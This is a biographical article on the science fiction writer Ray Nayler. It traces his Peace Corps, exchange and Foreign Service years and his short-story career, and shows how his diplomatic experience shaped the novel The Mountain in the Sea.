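# Ray Nayler: from US diplomat to science fiction novelist

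## What work did Nayler do before and during the years as a diplomat?

Ray Nayler (born 5 June 1976 in Alma, Quebec) is a Canadian-born American science fiction writer who worked for more than a decade as a US diplomat. His first novel, *The Mountain in the Sea* (2022), is about a species of octopus that may have developed its own symbols. It won the Locus Award for best first novel. His novella *The Tusks of Extinction* (2024), about the return of the woolly mammoth, won a Hugo Award. His next two novels were *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) and *Palaces of the Crow* (2026).

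Nayler was 46 when his first novel came out. By then he had lived in nine foreign countries, first as a volunteer teacher, then in student exchange work, and finally as a Foreign Service officer, a career diplomat who moves between posts abroad and in Washington. Judging how far these jobs shaped his fiction requires knowing their order, which short biographies often leave unclear. Most of the evidence comes from Nayler himself. Locus' *Ray Nayler* (2023), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine, has the best dated outline. He gave his fullest account in Liptak's *Learning the language*, an interview from 2024 that the writer Andrew Liptak published in May 2026.

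### A literature degree and odd jobs

Nayler's family moved to California when he was three, and he grew up in Fremont, on San Francisco Bay. He did badly at school. In Jackson and Nayler's *A Conversation in Progress* (2020), he said he finished 400th in a class of 440, so a two-year junior college was his only way into higher education. He went to Foothill College in Los Altos Hills, did well, and transferred to the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1996.

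Nayler wanted to be a writer, but the creative writing programme at Santa Cruz turned him down, so he studied modern literature. He worked full-time to support himself and played upright bass in a band. The teacher who mattered most to him was Earl Jackson, Jr. In the autumn of 1996, Jackson's course on detective fiction introduced him to semiotics, the study of signs and how they carry meaning, and to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In his last year he acted as Jackson's proxy, which gave him a professor's access to the library, and he sometimes spent twelve to fourteen hours a day there.

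He graduated in 1999. For the next four years he lived in the Bay Area and Toronto and took whatever jobs he could get, while small magazines published some of his crime stories. None of the accounts specifies the jobs. By 2003 he was back in San Francisco and, as he told Liptak, felt directionless and wanted a big change. He applied to the Peace Corps, the US government programme that sends volunteers abroad, usually for about two years, to teach or do development work.

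### Turkmenistan, then student exchanges

The Peace Corps first offered Nayler a post in Chad, but ruled it out when he mentioned that he knew people there, because the programme did not want volunteers to have acquaintances in the country. The second offer was Turkmenistan, a closed desert dictatorship. He could find very little about it and nearly refused. When he rang to ask what would happen if he refused, the woman on the line asked whether the place intimidated him, and he took the post.

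*Ray Nayler RPCV Science Fiction (Turkmenistan)*, on Peace Corps Worldwide, a site for former volunteers, dates his Peace Corps service to 2003–05. He lived with a host family for several months and learned Turkmen, then taught English at a university in Ashgabat, the capital. His colleagues there were Azerbaijanis, Armenians, Russians and others from across the former Soviet Union. They spoke Russian rather than Turkmen among themselves, and they taught it to him. The move to Turkmenistan also interrupted his publishing for years, because magazines still took submissions on paper.

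After two years he had no wish to go home. He found work in Moscow with an organisation that recruited for a high school exchange programme, and he travelled around Russia interviewing teenagers who hoped to spend a year in the United States. His employer was a contractor, but the State Department paid for the programme, so Nayler was working on an American government project five years before he became an American official.

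The same organisation then brought him to Washington, which he disliked as much as he had expected. He next worked for it in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Afghanistan, and returned to Moscow for what he remembers as a couple of years. His last move before the Foreign Service was to Tajikistan, where he was the organisation's country director for a couple of years. These moves all took place between 2005 and 2010, so either his stays in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Afghanistan were short or those in Moscow and Tajikistan were shorter than a couple of years. His work in Afghanistan is not on record.

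### How he entered the Foreign Service

Nayler says that he joined the Foreign Service "kind of under duress". In Tajikistan, he used to go hiking on Sundays with the US ambassador. On one hike, she told him that he would make a good Foreign Service officer and that the embassy would be giving the entrance test in about a month. He declined because he liked his job and had not been impressed by the officers he had met. She replied that the United States ambassador had just asked him to take the test, and that she would like to know when he had signed up. He signed up and, to his surprise, passed.

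Nayler is the only source for this story, which he told about fourteen years after the event. It fits Locus' outline, in which he joined from Tajikistan in 2010.

At that time, candidates who passed the written exam went on to a panel that reviewed short essays about their experience, and then to a day of oral assessment. Those who passed and obtained medical and security clearance joined a ranked list from which the State Department filled its orientation classes. Nayler remembers passing the oral stage and then waiting in line for a class. Candidates also choose a career track when they apply: consular, economic, management, political or public diplomacy. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Naland, a diplomat who entered in 1986, describes the same sequence of test, track and orientation class, followed by consular and Spanish training.

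An officer's tour abroad lasts two or three years, often after months of language training in the Washington area. New officers rank the openings on a list and the department decides; later in their careers they compete for particular jobs. Nayler spoke Russian and had worked for years in the former Soviet republics, but the department sent him to Ho Chi Minh City, and he had to learn Vietnamese. He has joked about the logic of this. He told Liptak that the constant moving suited him because every couple of years he had something new to learn.

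### Vietnam, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan, Kosovo

Nayler's first post was at the consulate in Ho Chi Minh City, where he was the officer for environment, science, technology and health. An officer in this role works with the host country's ministries, scientists and conservation groups, and reports to Washington on what they are doing. In August 2013, the newspaper Tuoi Tre News reported on a fair the consulate had held about the dugong, a plant-eating sea mammal in decline across much of its range, and on the young people who attended. Such a fair gives the consulate a friendly way to talk to Vietnamese students about their own coast, and may indirectly help the dugong. Nayler also travelled to the Côn Đảo islands for conservation projects during this posting.

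His second post was Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, a country he already knew from his exchange years. An undated directory entry, Poets & Writers' *Ray Nayler*, lists him there as Cultural Affairs Officer. It names the science fiction magazine *Asimov's* among the places that had published him, so it dates from around 2015 or later. A cultural affairs officer runs an embassy's exchanges, scholarships and arts programmes. Nayler had moved from the contractor that recruits exchange students to the department that pays for them.

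By early 2018 he was press attaché at the embassy in Baku, according to the author note with the *Q&A with Ray Nayler* in Asimov's. The job was very different from his work in Vietnam as an environment officer, a role in which someone can spend months on a single park or species. A press attaché deals with the day's news about the embassy by answering reporters, issuing statements, arranging interviews and telling the ambassador what the local papers are printing. In 2013, some years before he came, the U.S. Embassy in Azerbaijan listed its press service on its website separately from educational programmes and cultural exchanges. Nayler has said little about what he did in Baku, but in the same Q&A he named terrorism, the global security apparatus and class disparity among the things he confronted in everyday life in the Foreign Service.

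Nayler's last post abroad was in Pristina, the capital of Kosovo, where he was again Cultural Affairs Officer in December 2020. Three of his four known posts were in public diplomacy, which was probably his career track, though no source confirms it. The exception was the environmental job, which interviewers ask about most.

| Period | Place | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | Bay Area, Toronto | Various | Odd jobs |
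| 2003–05 | Turkmenistan | Peace Corps | Teaching English at a university |
| 2005–10 | Russia, Washington, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Afghanistan, Russia again, Tajikistan | Educational exchange organisation | Recruiting students; later country director in Tajikistan |
| After 2010 | Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | State Department | Environment, Science, Technology and Health officer |
| Around 2015 | Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan | State Department | Cultural Affairs Officer |
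| 2018 | Baku, Azerbaijan | State Department | Press attaché |
| 2020–22 | Pristina, Kosovo | State Department | Cultural Affairs Officer |
| From September 2022 | Washington | State Department, on loan to the US ocean agency | International advisor on marine protected areas |
| From August 2023 | Washington | George Washington University (residency) | Diplomatic fellow and visiting scholar |

Short biographies often confuse Nayler's diplomatic postings with his earlier time abroad. His own author notes tend to list all nine countries in one sentence and mention the Foreign Service in the next, so readers naturally connect the two. Books'n'Bytes' *Ray Nayler*, for instance, lists Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Afghanistan as places where he served as a Foreign Service officer. Of these, only Vietnam and Kyrgyzstan are correct, and the list omits Azerbaijan and Kosovo.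 His years in Russia and his time in Central Asia, apart from the Bishkek posting, came before he was a diplomat. He therefore joined the service already knowing Russian and long familiar with post-Soviet life, both of which influence much of his fiction.

The "two decades abroad" in the author notes is also a slight overstatement. From 2003 to 2022 is nineteen years, and in the 2018 Q&A Nayler estimated that he had already spent about two and a half of them in the United States, mostly in training. He therefore spent at most sixteen and a half years overseas.

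### Languages

French was Nayler's first language until he moved to California. Of the languages he learned as an adult, he has kept Russian best. He has read *War and Peace* in it, and in 2021 two magazines published his translations of stories by the Russian writer Anastasia Bookreyeva. *Biography*, on his website, also lists Turkmen, Albanian, Azerbaijani and Vietnamese. He claimed less in 2018, when he told *Asimov's* that he spoke some Azerbaijani but hadn't mastered it, and that his Turkmen, Kyrgyz, Tajik and Vietnamese were "just fragments now", because a language is hard to keep up after leaving the place where people speak it. He did not yet list Albanian, the main language of Kosovo, where he was posted next.

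### Back in Washington

Nayler returned to the United States in 2022, probably in September. BookBrowse's *Ray Nayler* (2022), updated on 12 September, still lists him as living in Pristina, while the author note on Fresh Fiction gives the same month as the start of his next job. He remained a State Department employee but worked on a temporary assignment, called a detail, at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for the oceans and the weather.

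He was an international advisor at NOAA's Marine Protected Areas Center, which is part of its Office of National Marine Sanctuaries. Some notes name the center and others the office, but they refer to the same post. A marine protected area is a stretch of sea where a government restricts fishing or other uses to conserve what lives there. After years of press and cultural work, he returned to the subject of his first tour. The detail began just before *The Mountain in the Sea*, his novel about the sea around a Vietnamese national park, was published that October.

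Nayler was due to start a residency at George Washington University in August 2023, with the title of Diplomatic Fellow and Visiting Scholar. His host there, the Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, is part of the university's school of international affairs and studies how science and technology affect security and relations between states. He still held that title in July 2024, according to MBARI's *Ray Nayler* (2024), the notice for a talk he gave on speculative fiction and scientific thinking at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California. It is unclear what else the residency involved.

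### Leaving the service

Nayler stopped being a diplomat at some point after this. His website biography describes him as a serving officer, and its newest entry is a story in the March/April 2024 issue of *Asimov's*, so the biography dates from early that year. By June 2026, the author note in Fantasy Book Critic's *Book review* (2026) no longer mentioned the Foreign Service and described the NOAA and university posts as the ones he had held "most recently". Books'n'Bytes calls him a former officer, but that page is weak evidence because it gets his postings wrong.

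Nayler left the Foreign Service between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Nayler, Ray* (2025) still described him as a Foreign Service officer in August 2025. This is the only evidence that might narrow the range, and it is weak because reference works often carry such descriptions over from one update to the next. Neither Nayler nor the State Department appears to have publicly given a date or a reason.

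### Two later degrees

According to his website biography, Nayler holds a master's degree in Global Diplomacy from SOAS, part of the University of London. He gives no year for the degree. Prospects' *Global Diplomacy (Online)*, a listing on a British careers site, shows that SOAS teaches it by distance learning. Nayler could have taken it while posted abroad, though whether he did is a guess.

The evidence for the doctorate is stronger because it comes from the university. *Matthew De Abaitua*, the University of Essex staff page of the novelist who supervised Nayler, lists a PhD in Creative Writing awarded to Ray Patrice Nayler on 11 June 2026. Patrice is one of his given names. The thesis discusses biorealism, "placetime" and ecological consciousness in his own first three books. He had already used "place-time" in the 2020 conversation with Jackson to mean a physical setting together with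 the culture and history that give it meaning and limit what the people in it can do.

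## How did Nayler build a short-story career alongside a full-time job?

Nayler had been publishing for nineteen years when *Asimov's* published his first science fiction story, "Mutability", in June 2015. Author notes usually date his career from that story, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction starts with a horror story from the winter of 1996. The bibliography on Nayler's website lists fourteen pieces of fiction from the years before he left for Turkmenistan.

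### Crime fiction, 1996–2003

Nayler decided at about sixteen to become a writer. The first two items on his list of publications date from 1996, the year he arrived at Santa Cruz: "Waiting", a literary story, and "The Ropes of the Lasso Inn", which appeared in the horror magazine *Deathrealm*. He remembers having a few stories in small journals before that, so the list probably leaves some out.

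He soon turned to crime fiction. He labels ten of the fourteen pieces noir, a bleak form of the genre in which the main character is often a criminal or a victim rather than a detective. They appeared in the British magazine *Crimewave*, in webzines such as *Blue Murder* and *Plots With Guns*, and twice in *Ellery Queen's Mystery Magazine*, one of the best-known American crime magazines. In 2001 alone he published five stories and *American Graveyards*, a detective novella from a small press in England. In 2003 he still felt that he had had no success as a writer.

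### One story in twelve years

Nayler's list of publications includes only one piece of fiction between June 2003 and June 2015, "The Idiot Birds", published on a website in 2009. He attributes the gap to postal submissions. Writers at that time mailed each manuscript with a stamped, self-addressed envelope for the magazine's reply, which often took six months or a year. Nayler used to send work to ten places at once, but in Turkmenistan he could not get return envelopes with American postage, and he had no address in the United States. He told Liptak that he could only submit again once magazines accepted work online.

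This explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. Four of his 2001 stories appeared in webzines, so a few crime markets were already online before he left. He also spent part of the period in Moscow and Washington, where internet access was easier than in Ashgabat. He may have submitted fewer stories while he was learning Russian and changing countries.

Nayler returned to poetry first. A webzine published his poem "Custer Shoots His Horse" in November 2012, and by the end of 2014 his bibliography has fifteen appearances in poetry and literary magazines. Judging by the titles, he wrote about home at least as much as about Asia. Five of the fifteen are sets of "suburban" poems, mostly sonnets, while "Wakhan (Narasimha)" is named after a mountain region of Afghanistan and Tajikistan. "August, Ashgabat" followed in 2016 and "Kyzyl-Orda", named after a city in Kazakhstan, in 2017.

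### "Mutability" and the hour before work

Nayler had the idea for "Mutability" in 2014. People remember little of what happened to them 50 or 80 years ago, and he guessed that human memory reaches back 100 to 120 years at most. Someone who lived for 1,000 years would therefore have only a long lifetime's worth of knowledge, and would keep changing without being able to remember who they had been.

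Nayler sent the story to *Asimov's* because his best friend's father had subscribed to it when Nayler was a child. The editor, Sheila Williams, asked for a fairly small rewrite of the ending and accepted the story. The critic Rich Horton then chose it for an annual anthology. Nayler says he began to think of more science fiction stories because a science fiction magazine had published this one, so his change of genre was partly luck. He has kept writing about memory. In a 2025 interview with *Asimov's*, he called it the theme he returns to most, and said he had come to see memory as a way of maintaining a present self rather than a store of past events.

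In 2018 Nayler told Asimov's that he wrote for an hour every morning before work, and sometimes in the evening or at weekends. An hour every day adds up to about nine 40-hour weeks a year. He does not count words. He begins by revising what he wrote the day before, which gets him back into the story and seems to prevent writer's block. He works slowly and revises heavily. In *On Writing*, a page of extracts from his interviews, he says that a finished first draft is often technically his thirtieth or fortieth. In 2025 he still described the same routine, with coffee and headphones.

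The job also meant that Nayler did not need to earn anything from fiction. Ten or fifteen years of trying to get published had convinced him that he would never make a living as a writer, and he had no interest in the usual alternatives of taking a master's degree in creative writing, teaching at a university or treating writing as a group activity. As a diplomat he could write about whatever interested him, and each new post gave him more material.

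### From one story a year to seven

In 2018 Nayler accurately described himself as "not at all prolific". His first five science fiction stories took three and a half years to appear, all in *Asimov's*. His output then rose quickly. The table counts the new science fiction and horror stories on his list and leaves out reprints, translations, literary fiction and books.

| Year | In *Asimov's* | Elsewhere |
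|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024, to April | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 15 |

Of the fifteen stories he published elsewhere, five appeared in *Clarkesworld*, three in *Nightmare* and two in *Lightspeed*. *Analog*, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, *Dark Matter*, Vice's *Terraform* and Tordotcom published one each. He also placed three literary stories in 2019 and 2020. He wrote *The Mountain in the Sea* and became a father during these years, although magazines can hold a story for months before printing it, so he must have written some of the stories earlier. He published fewer stories once his books began to come out.

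### The Istanbul Protectorate

Several of the stories share a future Istanbul, which has become a rich, self-governing enclave called the Protectorate. The bibliography site Author Wars lists "Winter Timeshare" (2017) as the first in the series and the novelette "Mender of Sparrows" (2022) as the sixth. "The Ocean Between the Leaves", "Return to the Red Castle" and "The Shadow of His Wings" come between them. The main invention in the series is the "blank", a body without a mind of its own that another person's mind can occupy for a time.

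*The Ocean Between the Leaves*, a 2019 novelette reprinted in Lightspeed, shows what this does to a society. Feride, an orphan, is a gardener at a mansion on the Bosporus, just outside the border. She scratches her hand on a thorn, the wound turns septic, and she ends up unconscious in intensive care. Fahri, who says he is her brother, pays for her treatment by catching "skips", people who have not returned the blanks they are using. Three captures could put him a week ahead on his payments. Citizens get pensions and insurance, while contractors like Fahri rent cells and pass through automatic checkpoints. Others queue in the cold for a lottery that offers citizenship to a few thousand people.

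The lottery resembles the American diversity visa, which consulates have issued to applicants drawn at random. Nayler has not said whether he had it in mind. He did say that in "Winter Timeshare" he was writing about things he encountered in the Foreign Service, from the security apparatus to tourism.

Nayler's choice of Istanbul is harder to credit to the State Department, because Turkey is not on any of his lists of countries where he lived and worked. He calls Istanbul the city he loves most in the world, and in 2018 he counted it among those he knew best. Longing for the city was one source of "A Threnody for Hazan" (2018), a time-travel novelette. The others were a popular book on the brain, an essay about the Second World War and a news report about a Moroccan fishmonger who was crushed in a garbage truck while trying to recover fish that the police had taken. Nayler says that a story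 needs two or three such ideas to collide.

### "A Rocket for Dimitrios"

A second series is set in an alternate history. In "The Disintegration Loops" (2019) and its sequel, the novella "A Rocket for Dimitrios" (2021), the United States has obtained alien technology. It has won the Second World War outright and does not have to share power with the Soviet Union.

Sylvia Aldstatt, the main character, reads the memories of the dead with the "loops", an alien device that puts her inside the network of connections between a dead person's brain cells. Nobody fully understands how it works. Each replay wears the memories down, as playing a magnetic tape does, and Sylvia's own fears get mixed up with them. In Istanbul she enters the mind of Dimitrios, a Greek speaker who got by in Russian, German and Turkish. He begins to talk to her, which should be impossible, and she may be seeing only what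 he wants her to see. The title echoes Eric Ambler's *A Coffin for Dimitrios* (1939), in which a crime writer in Istanbul pieces together the life of a dead criminal.

Many alternate histories are about a Nazi victory, but Nayler and his old teacher, Jackson, discuss what total victory would have done to the United States and its leaders. Nayler also wanted to know whether people in a declining empire could recognise the decline while living through it, and how long a country can keep believing in its own goodness as it moves towards authoritarianism. He published this while working as a cultural affairs officer in Kosovo, a job that partly involves making the United States attractive to foreigners.

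### The outsider's view

When Jackson asked for an experience abroad that had changed his writing, Nayler described living with his host family in Turkmenistan. After dinner he liked to shut himself in his room and read. Within five minutes, a host brother or sister would knock and ask whether he was ill, and five minutes later they would knock again. The family ate, talked and slept together, and took a closed door to mean that someone was sick, sad or offended. Nayler decided that explaining would not help, so he took his book to the living room and read beside his host brother, who was doing homework, and nobody interrupted him again.

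Nayler concluded from this that people communicating across cultures have to translate themselves, by working out what their behaviour signals in the other system and changing it. He thought they could not do it by looking for common ground. In 2018 he said that he spent most of his time as an outsider in societies he did not entirely understand, that he used this alienation in his fiction, and that distance let him see American life more clearly. By 2025 he was saying more bluntly that living abroad had taught him "what it means to be the alien".

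Living abroad gave Nayler a reason to feel like an outsider and plenty of detail for his stories, but he had felt like one long before then. When asked in 2018 which place had been the most challenging to live in, he named Fremont, the California suburb where he grew up, rather than Afghanistan or Turkmenistan. He said he had always felt out of place there without a good excuse for it.

### A robot teacher and a polar march

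The detail matters most in "Muallim" (2021), whose title is the Azerbaijani word for teacher. The government sends a robot to teach in a mountain village in Azerbaijan, where there are hardly any pupils and no technical support. Some villagers attack it, and the local blacksmith, a woman called Irada, keeps it running with the few tools she has. The robot seems bound to fail as a teacher but turns out to be useful in other ways.

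Reviewers singled out the setting of "Muallim." Tangent Online's *Asimov's, November/December 2021* found the author "obviously quite familiar" with the place and its people, and thought this made the story seem real. Horton (2022), in *Rich Horton Reviews Short Fiction*, called it a fine story. Classics of Science Fiction's *Is there any new territory for science fiction to explore* (2022) argued that the plot, in which a sentient robot proves as good as a human, is old, and that the story would probably have been weaker if set in Los Angeles. If that is right, the story owes much of its success to Nayler's diplomatic career, since he had worked at the embassy in Baku. The robot also resembles a Peace Corps volunteer, sent by a distant government to teach people it does not know, though this is a reader's inference, not something Nayler has said.

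"Sarcophagus" (2021) takes almost nothing from his postings. A man's mind arrives in a blank body on a frozen planet, where he finds that all his colleagues' transfers have failed. He sets out for a supply depot thirty kilometres away in a suit whose battery drains faster than the sun can charge it. A pale, four-limbed creature follows him through a maze of ice, and he throws an axe at it. Near the depot, he finds an alien's grave. After a storm wrecks his tent and knocks him out, the creature drags him to a warm cave. He discovers that the creature is the dead alien's protective suit, which can think, and it opens to let him in.

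SF Magazines' *Clarkesworld Readers’ Poll for 2021 Stories* rated the story good, praising its opening and suspense but finding the middle slow and the ending close to far-fetched, because an alien suit would have to keep a human alive. The icy setting probably comes more from Nayler's reading than from his Foreign Service work. As a boy, he read Robert Falcon Scott's entire polar journal and then Roald Amundsen's accounts. In the mistake at the centre of the plot, the man takes an attempt to help him for a threat because he has no idea what the creature's behaviour means. That mistake is closer to what Nayler says he learned in Turkmenistan.

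### Reading and translating Russian

Nayler names James Tiptree, Jr. and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem as his greatest influences in science fiction, followed by Philip K. Dick, Theodore Sturgeon, Ursula K. Le Guin, Fritz Leiber and Gene Wolfe. Outside the genre, he names Patricia Highsmith, whose psychological crime novels suit his noir beginnings, and Shakespeare, whose plays his mother took him to see from the age of five or six. He learned Russian from his colleagues in Ashgabat, which lets him read Lem in Russian translation, along with Soviet science fiction. In 2018 he was reading a novel by the Soviet Ukrainian writer Volodymyr Savchenko.

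He has also translated fiction from Russian. *Clarkesworld* published his translation of Anastasia Bookreyeva's science fiction story "Terra Rasa" in February 2021, and Samovar, a magazine of translated speculative fiction, published her horror story "Scissors" that October. Far more of his own stories have been translated into other languages. By the end of 2022 the Czech magazine *XB-1* had printed eight of them, and the French magazine *Bifrost* printed three between January 2022 and January 2023.

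### Readers' polls and the Sturgeon Award

Magazine readers noticed Nayler before award juries did. In *Asimov's* annual poll for stories published in 2020, "Father" came second and "Return to the Red Castle" third among the short stories, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Asimov's Reader Poll 2021*. He did better the next year, when "Muallim" won among the short stories, "A Rocket for Dimitrios" came second among the novellas, and "Año Nuevo" came second among the novelettes, according to the database's *Asimov's Reader Poll 2022*.

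*Clarkesworld*'s readers chose "Yesterday's Wolf" as the best story of 2021. Locus' *2021 Clarkesworld Readers' Poll Winners* (2022) lists "Sarcophagus" as tied for fourth, which was last place among the eight finalists because of the ties above it. According to Nayler's biography, the French version of "Father" also won a readers' award from *Bifrost*. These polls measure popularity among a magazine's existing readers, and *Asimov's* readers had seen a lot of his work. In the magazine's *37th Readers Awards Results* (2023), a subscriber from South Carolina called him "my favorite author" and was glad to find him there so regularly.

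The Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, for the year's best short science fiction, is a better test because a jury picks the winner from the whole field. Locus' *Hopkinson Wins Sturgeon* (2022) lists Nayler's "Sarcophagus" among the finalists that lost to Nalo Hopkinson. Nayler's biography mentions no Hugo or Nebula nomination for a magazine story.

### Later stories and a first collection

Nayler kept writing for *Asimov's* after his novels began to appear. His story in the March/April 2025 issue grew out of reading about the history of lobotomy, which led him to Metrazol, a drug doctors once used to cause seizures in mental patients. Patients looked terrified just before the seizure but could never describe what they had seen, because the seizure erased the memory. He thought the story might be too close to horror for *Asimov's* but sent it anyway. In an interview about the story, he announced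 "The Tin Man's Ghost", a novelette that continues the Disintegration Loops series, for later that year. He also said that he was still a Foreign Service officer and was learning Spanish at the State Department's training institute, so he cannot have left the service before 2025.

Nayler had no story collection by August 2025, when the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction last updated its entry on him. One called *Mender of Sparrows*, after his 2022 novelette, is reportedly due in early 2027, but its contents are unconfirmed. The title recalls a moment in "The Ocean Between the Leaves" when Fahri, feeding sparrows on a railway platform, sees that one has an artificial foot made of carbon fibre and glass and wonders who would take the time.

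## How did the years abroad shape The Mountain in the Sea?

Nayler began *The Mountain in the Sea* in 2019, just after his daughter was born, and finished it in late 2020. By then he was working in Kosovo, but the novel is set in Vietnam, his first diplomatic post. It is a first-contact story, in which humans meet another intelligent species, an octopus. Nayler's time abroad gave him the novel's islands, some of its politics and many examples of people misunderstanding each other. The octopus and the theory behind the book came from other sources, some of which predated his first job overseas.

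### Côn Đảo

Côn Đảo is an archipelago off the southern coast of Vietnam. Its national park covers fourteen islands and almost 20,000 hectares, of which 14,000 are sea, according to a site description filed with CMS, the UN convention on migratory species. Only about an eighth of that sea is strictly protected. More than 90% of Vietnam's sea turtle nesting takes place on one island, Bay Canh, according to *Con Dao through the journey of Sea Turtle rescue volunteers* (2025). The archipelago also has a grim history as a prison. Saigoneer's *'The Mountain in the Sea' Is a Meditation on Myths, Monsters*, a review from Vietnam, mentions the "tiger cages" that the French built there and the ghost of Võ Thị Sáu, a young revolutionary they executed.

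Nayler went to the islands as environment officer at the consulate in Ho Chi Minh City. In Publishers Weekly's *Octopus's Garden* (2022), he described a programme that brought American scientists there to teach local young people to photograph, record and better protect wildlife, and to report poaching. He also went several times on his own to explore. According to the publisher's author note, on the site of the Dutch bookshop Donner, he dived the reefs daily, but he told Liptak in 2024 that his visits totalled a couple of months. That was long enough to learn a small place well, and he wrote that he could turn his head and picture what would be there.

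Nayler remembers overfishing, poor enforcement of the park's rules and corruption as serious threats to the islands. Vietnam Tourism's *Con Dao National Park* describes the same waters as among the least disturbed on the country's coast. Both accounts could be true if the rest of the coast is in worse condition.

These threats all seem to appear in the novel. Its seas are nearly empty, and industrial ships hunt for whatever is left. According to a review on Hardcover's page for *The Mountain in the Sea*, residents and rangers have poached in the sanctuary, which suggests both weak enforcement and corruption. The islanders tell stories of a sea monster that kills fishers, divers and poachers. In an extract on BookBrowse, a diving guide recalls losing a customer near a wreck in twenty metres of water, where the currents are strong and visibility is about two metres. Nayler had dived off the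 islands himself, which probably helped him write such details.

He also took a campaign technique from his work in Vietnam. In Blue Labyrinths' *Octopuses, AI and the Future of the Nation State* (2023), he recalled that "Save the Whales" had made Americans care about the ocean by directing their sympathy to one appealing animal. He copied it with "Save the Dugong", although nobody knew whether any dugongs were left in Vietnam. Such a campaign aims to protect everything the animal needs to live, and the animal has to be appealing because few people would rally to save a sea slug. Nayler thinks he chose the octopus for the same reason, as a charismatic animal that would draw readers in. This is his most specific link between the job and the book.

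### The three plots

In the novel, a technology company called DIANIMA has bought Côn Đảo, forced out the inhabitants and closed the islands to outsiders. It makes artificial minds, from the AI that runs fishing ships to holographic companions for lonely people. Its founder, Arnkatla Mínervudóttir-Chan, suspects that the local octopuses could help her build a better artificial mind. The company brings in Ha Nguyen, a marine biologist who studies octopus intelligence. According to Kirkus Reviews' *THE MOUNTAIN IN THE SEA*, it has ordered that she be killed if she tries to leave.

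Two others live at the research station. Altantsetseg, a war veteran, guards it with a swarm of drones. Evrim is an android, supposedly the only conscious being humans have ever made. Several countries outlawed such research after Evrim's creation. Evrim has no gender and forgets nothing. Nayler wanted this perfect memory to make readers uneasy, because he believes people stay sane partly by revising their memories.

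Ha and Evrim discover that the octopuses have lived in a shipwreck for generations. In a review of *The Mountain in the Sea* for the arts magazine *4Columns*, Szremski describes a nursery in the wreck where the young play games and an altar for the bones of people the octopuses have killed. The animals make tools and weapons, and they display symbols on their skin. Ha and Evrim have to work out what the symbols mean before the octopuses or the company kills them.

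The second plot follows Eiko, a young programmer who wants to work for DIANIMA. The night before his job interview, kidnappers drug him and sell him to the *Sea Wolf*, a fishing ship that an AI controls. The ship uses slaves because humans are slightly cheaper than new machinery (Nicoll, 2023, *I'd Like To Be*). Son, another captive, comes from Côn Đảo. In the third plot, a mysterious woman hires Rustem, a Russian hacker, to find a way into Evrim's mind, the most complicated he has ever attacked.

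In his 2023 interview with Locus, Nayler promised readers that the three stories would come together. The New York Journal of Books review of *The Mountain in the Sea* found that they do so only thematically, and that some of the main characters never meet.

### Why a correct translation can fail

Nayler explained the idea at the centre of the book to Liptak in 2024. He thinks an interpreter can never convey what a speaker meant just by replacing each word with its exact equivalent, though most people assume this works. A remark's meaning depends partly on what people in a society normally say, to whom and for what reason. Translating the words doesn't convey that background, so listeners substitute their own.

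In his example, an American mentions that he doesn't really get along with his mother. Another American would hear a man being a little vulnerable about something ordinary, but a Turkmen who heard the same sentence in perfect Turkmen would conclude that the speaker is a bad person who doesn't understand the basics of family loyalty and can't be trusted with anything. Knowing the language better would not prevent this misunderstanding. The speaker may never find out what went wrong, because he doesn't think he said anything unusual.

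His other example comes from official meetings. An American diplomat thanks a deputy minister for his time and raises the matter at hand. The minister offers tea and asks whether his visitor is married and how many children he has. Nayler calls these questions "investigatory", though Americans tend to take them for ceremony. The minister wants to learn whether his visitor is quick to anger and speaks respectfully of other people, so that he can judge how to respond to him later. The American sees the two of them only as officials with business to settle. Nayler has picked up the minister's habit and asks people who want to get straight to business to say more about themselves.

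The questions about family supply the context that a translation leaves out. A casual remark about one's mother would also do the most damage during these questions.

"Never" is too strong, since travellers can buy train tickets with a phrasebook. The argument works best for conversations that depend on trust, including most diplomacy. Nayler gave these examples more than a year after the novel came out, so they could be hindsight. But in 2020, while still writing the novel, he told his old teacher Earl Jackson about his host family in Turkmenistan and the closed bedroom door, and drew much the same lesson.

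### From Turkmens to octopuses

An American and a Turkmen have the same kind of body, the same senses and a mother, but the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a sort of flatworm that lived about 500 million years ago and could probably see only light and shadow. An octopus has neurons throughout its body, and each arm can explore partly on its own. In the novel, Nayler borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the world as a species perceives it through its senses. Rustem also discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about whether a human can know what it is like to be a bat.

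Nayler felt that other first-contact stories had not fully explained how the aliens' language worked, so he started with the octopus's body. He drew on exaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. Humans, for example, speak with parts of the body that first served for breathing and eating. Octopuses can startle their prey by moving a dark patch across their skin, a display biologists call the "passing cloud". Nayler supposed that an octopus with a language would display it in the same way. He then asked what in its surroundings it would base its first symbols on, and drew a set of them, some of which appear on the book's cover.

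This gives Ha and Evrim a harder problem than any diplomatic interpreter faces. They can see the symbols, but as Nayler put it to GeekWire in 2022, "how do you figure out what they mean?" They have no dictionary and nobody who grew up with both languages, so they have to infer the words and the context together from what they can learn about how the octopuses live.

The octopuses also judge the humans. In *Almost a Mind Floating in the Ocean*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Nayler asked how another species would perceive humans, who have done so much damage, and whether it would want to deal with them at all. Unlike the minister, who had to question his visitor to find out what sort of person he was, the octopuses have already reached a conclusion from watching people empty the sea around them.

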